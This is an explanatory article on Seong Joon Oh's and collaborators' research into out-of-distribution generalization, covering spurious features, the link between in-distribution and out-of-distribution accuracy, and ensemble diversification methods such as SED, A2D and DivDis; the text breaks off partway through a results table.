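# Seong Joon Oh on out-of-distribution generalization and ensemble diversification

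## What distribution shift is and where Oh's work on it fits

Developers usually test a machine learning model on examples from the same source as its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the data the model is later used on come from a different source, such as another hospital, another camera or a later year. Test accuracy is then an unreliable guide to accuracy on the new data, which is often much lower. Seong Joon Oh, a machine learning researcher at KAIST in South Korea, has worked on this problem with several groups of co-authors, mostly using image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes.

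### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same probability distribution as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, illustrate the difference because each camera stays in one place and its background barely changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an animal classifier on pictures from ten camera locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of pictures taken at those locations on other days and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at the new locations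 was still more than double. The wider scenery is therefore only part of the problem, though a cropped picture keeps some background along with the local light and camera angle.

The same authors tested a commercial image recognition service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

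Suppose an animal classifier has learned to recognize cows largely by the grass around them. It can encounter two kinds of OOD data. A cow on a beach looks unlike the training pictures but belongs to a class the model has seen. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) call this a covariate shift in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. A camel is a semantic shift if the training set had no camels, and every answer the model can give is then wrong.

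OOD generalization means predicting correctly on OOD data whose classes the model trained on, such as calling the cow on the beach a cow. OOD detection means telling whether an input is OOD, usually by computing a score and flagging the input if the score passes a threshold. For the camel, a flag is the only useful response. Both tasks make sense for the cow on the beach, and a system can name the animal correctly and still flag the picture as unusual. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore test detection on both kinds of shift.

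Reliance on the background can also impair out-of-distribution detection. A model that relies on fields as a cue may give a camel in a green field an ordinary score and so fail to flag it. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this effect as underexplored compared with the harm to classification.

### Why the training data cannot settle which feature to use

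Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is, and training looks for a model f that makes the average loss over the n training examples small:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ is its label. The formula doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the label. If grass appears with cows in the training pictures, using the grass to predict the label lowers the loss.

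Grass is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but misleads on other data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines this formally by splitting the input x into a core part and a spurious part. Among pictures with a given label, the core part (the animal's shape, say) has the same distribution in training and test data, while the distribution of the spurious part changes. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other examples, namely image textures, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data. In the audio tests of *SpurAudio* (2026), classifiers that learn from a few clips became less accurate as the background sounds of one class came to match those of other classes.

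An extreme case shows why more data of the same sort does not help. In a training set of cows and camels where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model that classifies by the animal's shape labels every picture correctly, and so does a model that classifies by the background. Their training losses are equal. Their accuracies are also equal on any number of new pictures from the same source, because only cows on sand or camels on grass could distinguish the two models, and the source contains neither. If the backgrounds are swapped, the first model's accuracy stays at 100% while the second's drops to zero.

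D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out performance on ID data. If the procedure is sensitive only to ID performance, it returns an arbitrary one of these models. They tested this on deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying details as minor as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. ID performance held steady, but behavior on purpose-built stress tests varied in every application.

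They separate this from a harder case, in which the spurious feature carries information that the core features lack. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a diagnostic network learned to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on ID data has to use the marks, and choosing a model by ID accuracy would select the wrong one.

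Even when several features fit the training data equally well, networks do not learn them equally often. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, which was presented at ICLR in 2022 and is the starting point for Oh's work on shift. They built training data from simple synthetic images of geometric shapes in which color, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so that any one of the four was enough for perfect training accuracy. At test time they separated the cues, so that an image with the color of one class and the shape of another showed which cue a network was using.

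All three network designs tested relied most on color. Two of them predicted the class indicated by color nearly 100% of the time, and matched the other cues only at the chance rate of 33%. The third, a ResNet20, also made some use of scale, shape and orientation. The ranking of cues changed little across ten random initializations. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. That result was less clear-cut, and the three cues together did not account for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used some unlabeled cue.

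Scimeca and colleagues attribute the networks' preference for certain cues to simplicity. They estimated the complexity of each cue by the size of the smallest network that could memorize its labels, and got about 1,200 parameters for color, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. Earlier theory puts the chance that randomly chosen weights produce a function f at no more than roughly 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights. The evidence for a general law is thin, because the study tested only four cues in a toy dataset and used parameter counts in place of K(f), which nobody can compute exactly. More important for the later work, the study showed that networks that rely on shape or scale can fit the lockstep data just as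 well, though ordinary training seldom finds them. Scimeca and colleagues found them by training on data where only that cue predicted the label.

### Choosing a model by its ID accuracy

Someone who trains fifty models must choose which to keep, often without labeled OOD data to compare them on. Around 2020, people commonly kept the model with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data (the ID validation set). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared that rule with two others in DomainBed, a testbed for methods that learn from several data sources, or domains, and are then tested on a new one. Its first version included nine algorithms and seven datasets, and they trained 45,900 networks. Under all three rules, no specialized algorithm beat the average of plain ERM by more than a point. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*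 (2026) credits DomainBed with revealing that earlier gains in the field came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains when the model was chosen by ID validation. Choosing by accuracy on a training domain held out from training gave 63.8%. Choosing with data from the test domain gave 68.9%, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call that rule an oracle and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. ID validation was therefore the better of the two rules a practitioner could use. On the dataset made from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, however, it reached 47.2% against the oracle's 52.7%, so the candidates included better models that ID validation did not select. ID validation assumes that training and test data are alike, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that its good results did not make it the right way to choose a model.

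A year later the rule acquired strong empirical backing. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted the OOD accuracy of each against its ID accuracy. On many pairs of datasets the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2, which stretches differences near the top of the scale. The line was fitted to 219 models for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, using a new test set collected to replicate the original. It had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models lost accuracy on the new pictures but largely kept their ranking. Old methods such as nearest neighbors fell on the same lines as neural networks, and longer training or more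 ID data only moved a model along its line. If that pattern holds, choosing a model by ID accuracy sacrifices almost no out-of-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also gave a simple theoretical explanation of why lines appear. In their setup, two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and the shift multiplies the class means by α, multiplies the spread by γ and pushes the means in a random direction. Linear classifiers then lie near a line of slope α/γ, and get closer to it as the number of dimensions grows. The proof assumes that the direction of the push is independent of what the classifiers have learned. A change of background breaks this assumption for classifiers that rely on background, because it pushes the means in exactly the direction that lowers their accuracy.

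The authors also reported exceptions. On tissue slides, models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. On camera-trap pictures, models trained from scratch gave an R² of only 0.54. Later papers found more exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found datasets with a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that existing algorithms for predicting OOD performance failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations.

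### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions or weights of several models. The simplest kind is the deep ensemble, in which networks of the same design are trained independently on the same data from different random seeds. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed it as a way to measure uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They used five networks by default and found that the ensemble's predictions were more uncertain on OOD inputs.

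There are three main ways to use an ensemble's members: average their predictions (either the class probabilities or the raw scores behind them), average their weights into a single network, called a "model soup", or pick the best member and discard the rest. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared all three on 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. Each version had been trained further on ImageNet with different settings.

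| Use of the 72 models | Cost of one prediction | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best on ImageNet | one model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Average the predictions | all the models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Average the weights | one model | 79.97% | 51.45% |

The soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points better on the shifted sets, so anyone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have rejected it. Averaging weights works here because all the models started from the same pretrained weights and seem to have ended in the same low-error region. Networks with unrelated starting points may not end in the same region, so averaging their weights may not work.

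Choosing a criterion for selecting the best ensemble member is an old problem. Rubinstein and colleagues use an oracle, which selects the member with the highest accuracy on each OOD test set. This measures whether the ensemble contains a good model, but a user without OOD labels could not find that model this way.

An ensemble also adds little if its members are all alike. If they all recognize cows by the grass, their average will too, and their agreement about a camel in a field will be mistaken for confidence. The shortcut study suggests that changing the random seed alone may not change the dominant cue, though the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues show that seeds do change some behavior. Rubinstein and colleagues encourage diversity more forcefully. Their Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) trains the members to disagree on hard examples, and their Predictive Diversity Score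 (PDS) treats disagreement as a sign of an OOD input.

### Oh's group and the two papers

Oh received a doctorate from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in 2018, with a thesis on the privacy and security implications of computer vision and machine learning. Oh then spent three and a half years at NAVER AI Lab, where Oh and Luca Scimeca were equal first authors on the shortcut study. Oh spent the next four years at the University of Tübingen and is now an associate professor at KAIST. Oh leads the Scalable Trustworthy AI group, which also moved from Tübingen to KAIST.

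Oh's group now focuses on the problems that make large models, such as language models, untrustworthy. It says these models produce false statements, fail at continual learning, store information that is hard to correct, leak private information and need too much computing power. The group proposes keeping knowledge in external modules that people can read and edit, and leaving reasoning and generalization to the model. Distribution shift is not on the group's list of problems, though robustness remains one of Oh's stated interests.

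Damien Teney, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, is first author of the 2023 paper on ID and OOD accuracy. Alexander Rubinstein, of the Tübingen AI Center, is first author of the 2024 paper on ensembles, whose co-authors include Scimeca and Teney. Oh co-authored both papers and shares credit for their claims with the other authors.

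## Checking whether in-distribution accuracy can choose the model

An invented example shows how choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy can fail. Two classes of animal are equally common. The animal's shape points to the right class in 85% of pictures, ID or OOD. The background points to the right class in 95% of ID pictures but in only 20% of OOD pictures. If a model follows the background on a random share w of the pictures and the shape on the rest, its accuracies in percent are:

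ID accuracy = 85 + 10w

OOD accuracy = 85 − 65w

A model that ignores the background scores 85% on both ID and OOD data. One that follows it half the time scores 90% ID and 52.5% OOD, and one that always follows it scores 95% ID and 20% OOD. Each point of ID accuracy gained this way lowers OOD accuracy by 6.5 points. Standard training pushes the model towards always following the background (w = 1). If the two cues' errors are independent, no combination of them beats the background alone on ID data, because the background is more likely to be right whenever they disagree.

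The models here differ in ID accuracy, unlike in the case of cows on grass and camels on sand, but the one with the highest ID accuracy is the worst on OOD data. Teney and colleagues call it misspecification when the best model on ID data is not the best on OOD data. Earlier studies had almost never reported it outside constructed cases, so in their 2023 paper they looked for it in datasets that researchers already used.

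### A theorem for linear models

The trade-off can arise even in linear regression. In the setup of Teney and colleagues, the target y depends on some invariant features in the same way everywhere. Each spurious feature is a copy of y with noise added, and the size α of that noise differs between ID and OOD data:

y = γ·x_inv + noise

x_spu = y + α·noise

Theorem 1 compares two regressions fitted on ID data, one of which uses an additional spurious feature. The extra feature lowers the loss on ID data, but it raises the loss on OOD data if the size of its noise changes enough between ID and OOD data. "Loss on OOD data" here means the loss of the ID-fitted regression on OOD data, as in the proof. The printed statement of the theorem instead uses the loss after refitting the regression on OOD data, which an extra feature could never raise.

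A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Let y have variance 1, and let the only feature be spurious, with α = 0.5 on ID data. The best coefficient is then 0.8, which reduces the mean squared error on ID data from 1 (for always predicting the average) to 0.2. If α rises to 2 on OOD data, the same coefficient gives an error of 2.6, so the model would have done better without the feature.

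Teney and colleagues call the theoretical possibility "quite obvious" and put little weight on the theorem. They cared more about showing that the pattern occurs in real data.

### The Camelyon17 experiment

Teney and colleagues' main evidence comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides on which a model must tell tumor from normal tissue. The ID and OOD slides come from different hospitals. They started with ten DenseNet-121 image networks that the benchmark's creators had trained with different random seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, from scratch with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models.

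To cover a wider range of behavior, they repeated the retraining with 24 linear classifiers at a time, under a loss that pushes the 24 apart:

L = L_classification + λ · L_diversity

L_diversity = Σₓ Σᵢ<ⱼ ∇ₕgᵢ(h) · ∇ₕgⱼ(h), with h = f(x)

Here f is the frozen network, h is the set of features it computes for a training picture x, and gᵢ is the i-th classifier. The gradient ∇ₕgᵢ(h) is the direction in which a change in the features would raise the classifier's top class score fastest. For a linear classifier, that is just the weight vector of the class it predicts. The dot product of two gradients is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so a penalty on it drives them to rely on different ones. Teney and colleagues chose 24 classifiers and λ = 10 because these values gave a wide range of ID accuracies. (SED, a later method, acts on the models' predictions instead.)

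The ERM models built on any one pretrained network differed little in ID accuracy. Within that narrow range, higher ID accuracy tended to go with lower OOD accuracy among models trained for different numbers of epochs, in nearly all ten cases. The trend is so faint that it is visible only in zoomed-in plots.

The diverse classifiers showed this much more clearly. Their ID accuracies extended down towards 70%, and as ID accuracy rose, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell. The classifiers that were most accurate on the new hospital's slides were therefore not the most accurate on the familiar ones. The pattern was clearer for some pretrained networks than for others. Teney and colleagues also applied the penalty only to last layers, because applying it to whole networks takes too much computing power, and they leave open whether fully diverse networks would behave the same way.

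### Five further datasets

Teney and colleagues then trained standard models on five more datasets without the diversity penalty, using ERM and common alternatives such as balancing the classes. They ran each method with ten seeds and recorded ID and OOD performance after every epoch. In an appendix, they report inverse patterns "to different extent" on four of the five datasets, and the extent varies widely.

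The trade-off is clear on WildTime-arXiv, where a small language model sorts the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories and the OOD abstracts come from a different period. It appears between epochs of a single run and between methods. Waterbirds also shows a clear trade-off, both for fine-tuned networks (whose pretrained weights all continue to train) and for linear classifiers on frozen features. But Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset that pairs two classes of bird with two types of background and reverses the pairing in the test set, so it was deliberately built much like the invented example above.

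On CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, fine-tuned models reached their best ID and OOD scores at different epochs, but when only a linear classifier was trainable, the model with the best ID score was nearly the best OOD. On Yearbook, a set of school portraits from different years, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the very best models. Teney and colleagues argue that this trade-off still matters because leading methods differ by similar amounts. On MIMIC-Readmission, where the task is to predict whether a hospital patient will soon return, there was essentially no trade-off. Balancing the classes improved both scores, and choosing models by OOD performance would have added only a marginal gain.

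Among the datasets not built to contain a reversal, the clear cases are Camelyon17 and WildTime-arXiv, and fine-tuned CivilComments is a weaker one. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the metric may also contribute to the reversal, because the OOD score is the accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as one kind of bird on one kind of background, while the ID score is an average.

### Why earlier studies missed the pattern

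Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned many pretrained networks on many pairs of datasets. Their plots of out-of-distribution against in-distribution accuracy showed rising lines, vertical lines, low horizontal lines and shapeless clouds. They reported no case in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

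Teney and colleagues reproduced one of these patterns from their own Camelyon17 results by keeping only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and putting all ten pretrained networks on one plot. The downward trends disappeared and a vertical line remained. Fixing the number of epochs removes most of the variation in which the trade-off appeared, and pooling the pretrained networks adds large, unrelated differences in OOD accuracy. An ordinary experimental design can therefore hide an inverse pattern, though this does not show that Wenzel and colleagues' other datasets contained one.

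Wenzel and colleagues varied the network design to get varied behavior. Teney and colleagues doubt this is enough, since quite different designs can share the same preferences for simple features and fail in similar ways.

Selecting models by ID accuracy hides the pattern even more. One 2023 benchmark study tuned every method for the highest ID accuracy, all of which reached 98–99%, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. A correlation would be very hard to detect across such a narrow range of ID accuracies.

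### Four kinds of shift, and the advice

Teney and colleagues arrange the patterns by how far the OOD data lie from the training data. They describe the ordering as informal.

| Shift | Typical pattern across models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (positive transfer) | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | ImageNet to its replication |
| Larger (underspecification) | Similar ID accuracy with varying OOD accuracy, or no clear trend | Sketches to photographs |
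| Larger still (misspecification) | OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises | Camelyon17 |
| Extreme (no transfer) | Every model has low OOD accuracy | Infographics to quick drawings |

Under a mild shift, a developer can focus on improving ID accuracy. Under underspecification or misspecification, the developer has to supply the missing information about which features to use, for instance by building in a known invariance, altering the training images without changing what their labels should be, or training on several domains. Teney and colleagues offer no remedy for the extreme case.

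Wenzel and colleagues advised practitioners that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". Teney and colleagues instead recommend tracking several metrics, such as accuracy on several distributions. They suggest comparing epochs within one model, because differences between pretrained networks can hide the trend. They also warn against discarding models with lower ID accuracy before testing them on OOD data, because the best model may be among them.

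This is easier for a researcher with a labeled OOD test set than for someone about to deploy a model without one. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to identify models with high OOD accuracy. They also don't treat the trade-off as inevitable. Other methods that use knowledge of the task had already exceeded both their best ID accuracy and their best OOD accuracy on Camelyon17.

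### Objections from reviewers

Some reviewers of an earlier version found the message unsurprising, since few people would deny that focusing on ID accuracy may give suboptimal OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues answered this and other objections in an appendix. They replied that they would like the point to be self-evident, but that published papers had recommended exactly that focus.

A related complaint was that nobody had claimed the positive correlation was universal. Teney and colleagues agreed that the accuracy-on-the-line experiments support only the claim that the correlation is surprisingly common. They objected to researchers assuming the correlation and discarding models with lower ID accuracy, because those researchers can't then use the remaining models to test the assumption.

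Reviewers also asked why the paper concentrated on Camelyon17. The authors added the five other datasets, which they say they picked without knowing what patterns to expect. They also pointed out that their claim was that counterexamples exist, and a single real one is enough to show that a positive correlation needs checking.

That reply is sound, but it only partly settles whether to select models by ID accuracy in practice. If inverse patterns are rare, ID accuracy is still a good criterion for someone with no OOD labels. Teney and colleagues concede that it is difficult to estimate how often these patterns occur, and add that earlier studies may have systematically overlooked them.

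### Label noise as a cause

Later work has identified conditions that produce an inverse correlation. Sanyal and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) trace the effect of noisy data to memorization. The relevant features can't predict wrong labels, so a model that fits every training label has to memorize the wrong ones using irrelevant ("nuisance") features. The model then becomes sensitive to any shift in those features.

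For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound. Under their conditions, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. σ is the spread of the shift, and γ measures how directly the shift opposes those weights. C is the largest score the classifier gives to any unshifted input. The bound applies when τγk is at least C, and it then rises as k increases. In simulations with noisy labels, adding training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier learned to use more nuisance features.

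They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images. In the training set, object type was tied to geographic region, and the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive for networks trained on clean labels. It was weaker but still positive for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

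Noise in half the labels is a lot, and in a similar experiment on colored digits the correlation stayed positive at low noise rates. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations without label noise were not enough to reverse the correlation in their datasets. It did reverse on Waterbirds with no added noise, probably because Waterbirds flips the link between background and label, while the colored-digit test only weakens the link between color and label.

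### Failures hidden by averaging

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also conceal a negative one over much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of S examples on which ID and OOD accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible. It gives each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimizes

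corr(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σⱼsⱼ)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the intended size. On chest X-rays from a hospital outside the training data, the correlation was 0.85 over all 71,433 images but −0.83 over a subset of 50,000. At one camera-trap location, it was 0.89 over all the pictures but −0.40 over about a quarter of them. Pictures left out of the selected subsets tended to resemble the training data, such as a bobcat centered in daylight. The selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

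A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using some models and measured the correlations on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Small subsets of the most misclassified examples usually gave a correlation near zero or only weakly negative, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. On PACS, which tests models on sketches, they found a correlation of −0.30 in a subset containing only 6% of the examples.

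Across 944 models of many designs, the overall correlation on Camelyon17 was 0.99 for one unseen hospital and 0.80 for another. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which compared classifiers built on the same pretrained network, but it shows how much the pattern depends on the models compared. OODSelect found a subset of 30,000 slide images from the first hospital with a correlation of −0.90, and a subset of 60,000 from the second with a correlation of −0.62. The second result is shaky because the rank correlation, which outlying models affect less, was +0.28 on the same subset.

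Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues question the benchmarks themselves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025, presented at ICLR in 2026). They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make spurious features harmful, so that a model can exploit those features and still do well on the test. Teney and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, since misspecification in their usage produces an inverse correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line.

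Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article about this work, describes a model trained to spot collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Relying on tubes would improve the model's accuracy on a test set where treated patients also have them, but would harm patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

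One could reasonably reply that a feature may not be spurious in any sense that matters if it keeps predicting the label across the real-world shifts in benchmarks. But according to the aggregation paper, such a feature can still harm a particular group of patients while average performance improves. How much weight to give that harm depends on who will use the model and how serious its mistakes would be.

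### Validating on OOD data and using earlier layers

Oh's later work with Arnas Uselis uses OOD data to make the choice. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, take a frozen pretrained network and train a separate linear classifier on the output rₗ(x) of each layer l:

ILCₗ(x) = Wₗrₗ(x) + bₗ

They then keep the layer whose classifier is most accurate on a labeled OOD validation set. In what they call the zero-shot setting, they train the classifiers only on ID data. They compare this method with retraining the network's last layer, a common approach that relies on the features just before that layer.

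| Dataset | Retrained last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA (faces) | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA (faces, several spurious features) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The figures are accuracies on the worst-scoring group, with no OOD data used for training. Gains were much smaller under other shifts: 1 to 5 points on average for pictures with added noise or blur, and 2 points or less for stylized and unusual versions of ImageNet pictures. When OOD examples were also available for training, earlier layers helped most if those examples were few. With at most 3% of the OOD data, the advantage was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

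Uselis and Oh suggest that the final features are too specialized to the training data. On the face datasets, they measured how far test pictures lay from training pictures of the same group, relative to the distances among the training pictures. For rare groups, this relative distance was larger in the final features than in features from earlier layers.

Although the method is called "zero-shot", it uses OOD labels to choose the layer. A developer without OOD labels could still try a fixed rule, such as moving back one layer. That raised accuracy on all three datasets in the table, and on Waterbirds it brought accuracy to 86.7%, achieving nearly all of the gain. On CelebA the best results came from further back, and a developer would need OOD data to find out how far.

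## Training an ensemble of models that disagree

A good rule for choosing a model does not help if all the candidates make the same mistake, and training them from different random seeds may not prevent that. Adding a term to the training loss that penalizes agreement can make the models disagree, but it is hard to decide which inputs they should disagree on. A labeled training picture has one correct answer, so if two models disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong.

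### Disagreement on unlabeled OOD data

Two methods from 2022 apply the penalty to a separate set of unlabeled OOD pictures, while the models still have to fit the training labels. With the training set of cows on grass and camels on sand, the first model might call a cow on sand a camel. A second model that also uses the background would agree and incur the penalty, but one that uses the animal's shape would call it a cow and avoid the penalty.

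Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another, because training them simultaneously proved unstable. They call their method D-BAT, but Rubinstein and colleagues call it A2D. For each OOD picture, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models give to the class the first model predicts. The penalty is

A2D = −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

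If both models give the class a probability of 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the expression is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.20. The second model can move its probability to any other class, since the formula doesn't specify which class is correct.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case. Two features, such as color and shape, predict the label equally well in training, and the first model uses only color. The proof assumes that the OOD data contain equal amounts of the color and shape combinations missing from training, and it shows that the second model then learns to use only shape.

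In one experiment, the color of a handwritten digit predicted its class in training but not in testing. ERM got 12.3% accuracy, and the better of two A2D models got 90.2%. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabeled slides came from the test hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different hospital. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, a single model gained less than a percentage point.

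Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put several output layers, or heads, on one shared network. They point out that disagreement alone does not guarantee different features. In a task with two classes, a head that reverses every prediction of another disagrees with it completely while using exactly the same features. Their method, DivDis, therefore makes the heads' predictions ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ on OOD data as close to statistically independent as possible, by minimizing their mutual information:

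I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's. After training, the developer labels a few OOD pictures (typically 16) on which the heads differ most, and keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-scoring group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks.

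Both methods are hard to apply to ImageNet. It isn't obvious which unlabeled pictures would break ImageNet's links between features and labels. Both methods also compare every pair of models, so 5 models require 10 comparisons but 50 models require 1,225.

### Disagreement on hard training examples

SED does without the OOD pictures. Rubinstein and colleagues apply the A2D penalty to the training set itself, giving more weight to examples that the ensemble gets wrong. For example n in a batch, the weight is

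αₙ = Lₙ / (mean loss over the batch)²

Lₙ is the cross-entropy loss of the ensemble's averaged raw scores, and it is high when the ensemble gives the correct class a low probability. If a batch has three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0, the mean loss is 0.8. Dividing each loss by the square of the mean, 0.64, gives weights of about 0.31, 0.31 and 3.13, so the hard example counts ten times as much as either easy one.

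Dividing by the square of the mean, rather than the mean itself, keeps the weights small early in training, when a high loss is a poor guide to which examples are hard. The penalty then grows as the ensemble improves. If all three losses were ten times larger, the weights would be ten times smaller, at about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.31. An ensemble that spreads its probability evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9 on every example, which gives each a weight of only 0.14.

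The full objective for M models and N training examples is

L_SED = L_main + λ / (N·M(M − 1)) · Σₙ Σₘ<ₗ stopgrad(αₙ) · A2D(pᵐ(xₙ), pˡ(xₙ))

L_main is the members' average cross-entropy loss, which pushes each of them to predict the correct labels. The constant λ sets the strength of the disagreement penalty. The stopgrad operation treats each weight as a fixed number when computing gradients, so training can't reduce the penalty by changing the weights.

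SED reduces computation in two ways. For each batch, it picks a random pair of models and computes the penalty only for that pair. It also trains only the last two layers of each model, on top of a shared, frozen backbone. The backbone is DeiT-3B, a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection.

Hard examples are an imperfect substitute for OOD data. In slides for a talk on SED, Rubinstein and colleagues list the kinds of pictures on which models tend to disagree: pictures with several valid labels, pictures where one class is a subtype of another, and pictures that are easy to confuse. None of these has to involve a spurious feature. In the cow and camel example, a model that uses the background can easily classify all the training pictures, and none of those pictures shows the new combinations that the A2D proof requires. SED is more likely to work when the training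 set includes a few exceptions, because a model that relies on the background will get them wrong. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a theoretical justification and an explanation of when it should help.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues compared SED with ordinary deep ensembles, ensembles trained with varied hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and their own versions of A2D and DivDis. They trained only the last layers in all of these. They trained the A2D and DivDis models to disagree on unlabeled pictures from ImageNet-R, one of the test sets. Unlike the original method, their version of A2D trained the models simultaneously.

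ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because ResNets misclassified them. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. A single model scored 37.9% on ImageNet-A and 44.7% on ImageNet-R. The table gives both accuracies in the same order for ensembles of five models.

| Method | Best member (chosen with test labels) | Averaged predictions | Averaged weights |
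|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 37.9 / 44.9 | 39.9 / 46.3 | 36.7 / 44.6 |
| Varied hyperparameters | 38.5 / 45.4 | 39.9 / 46.5 | 35.3 / 44.1 |
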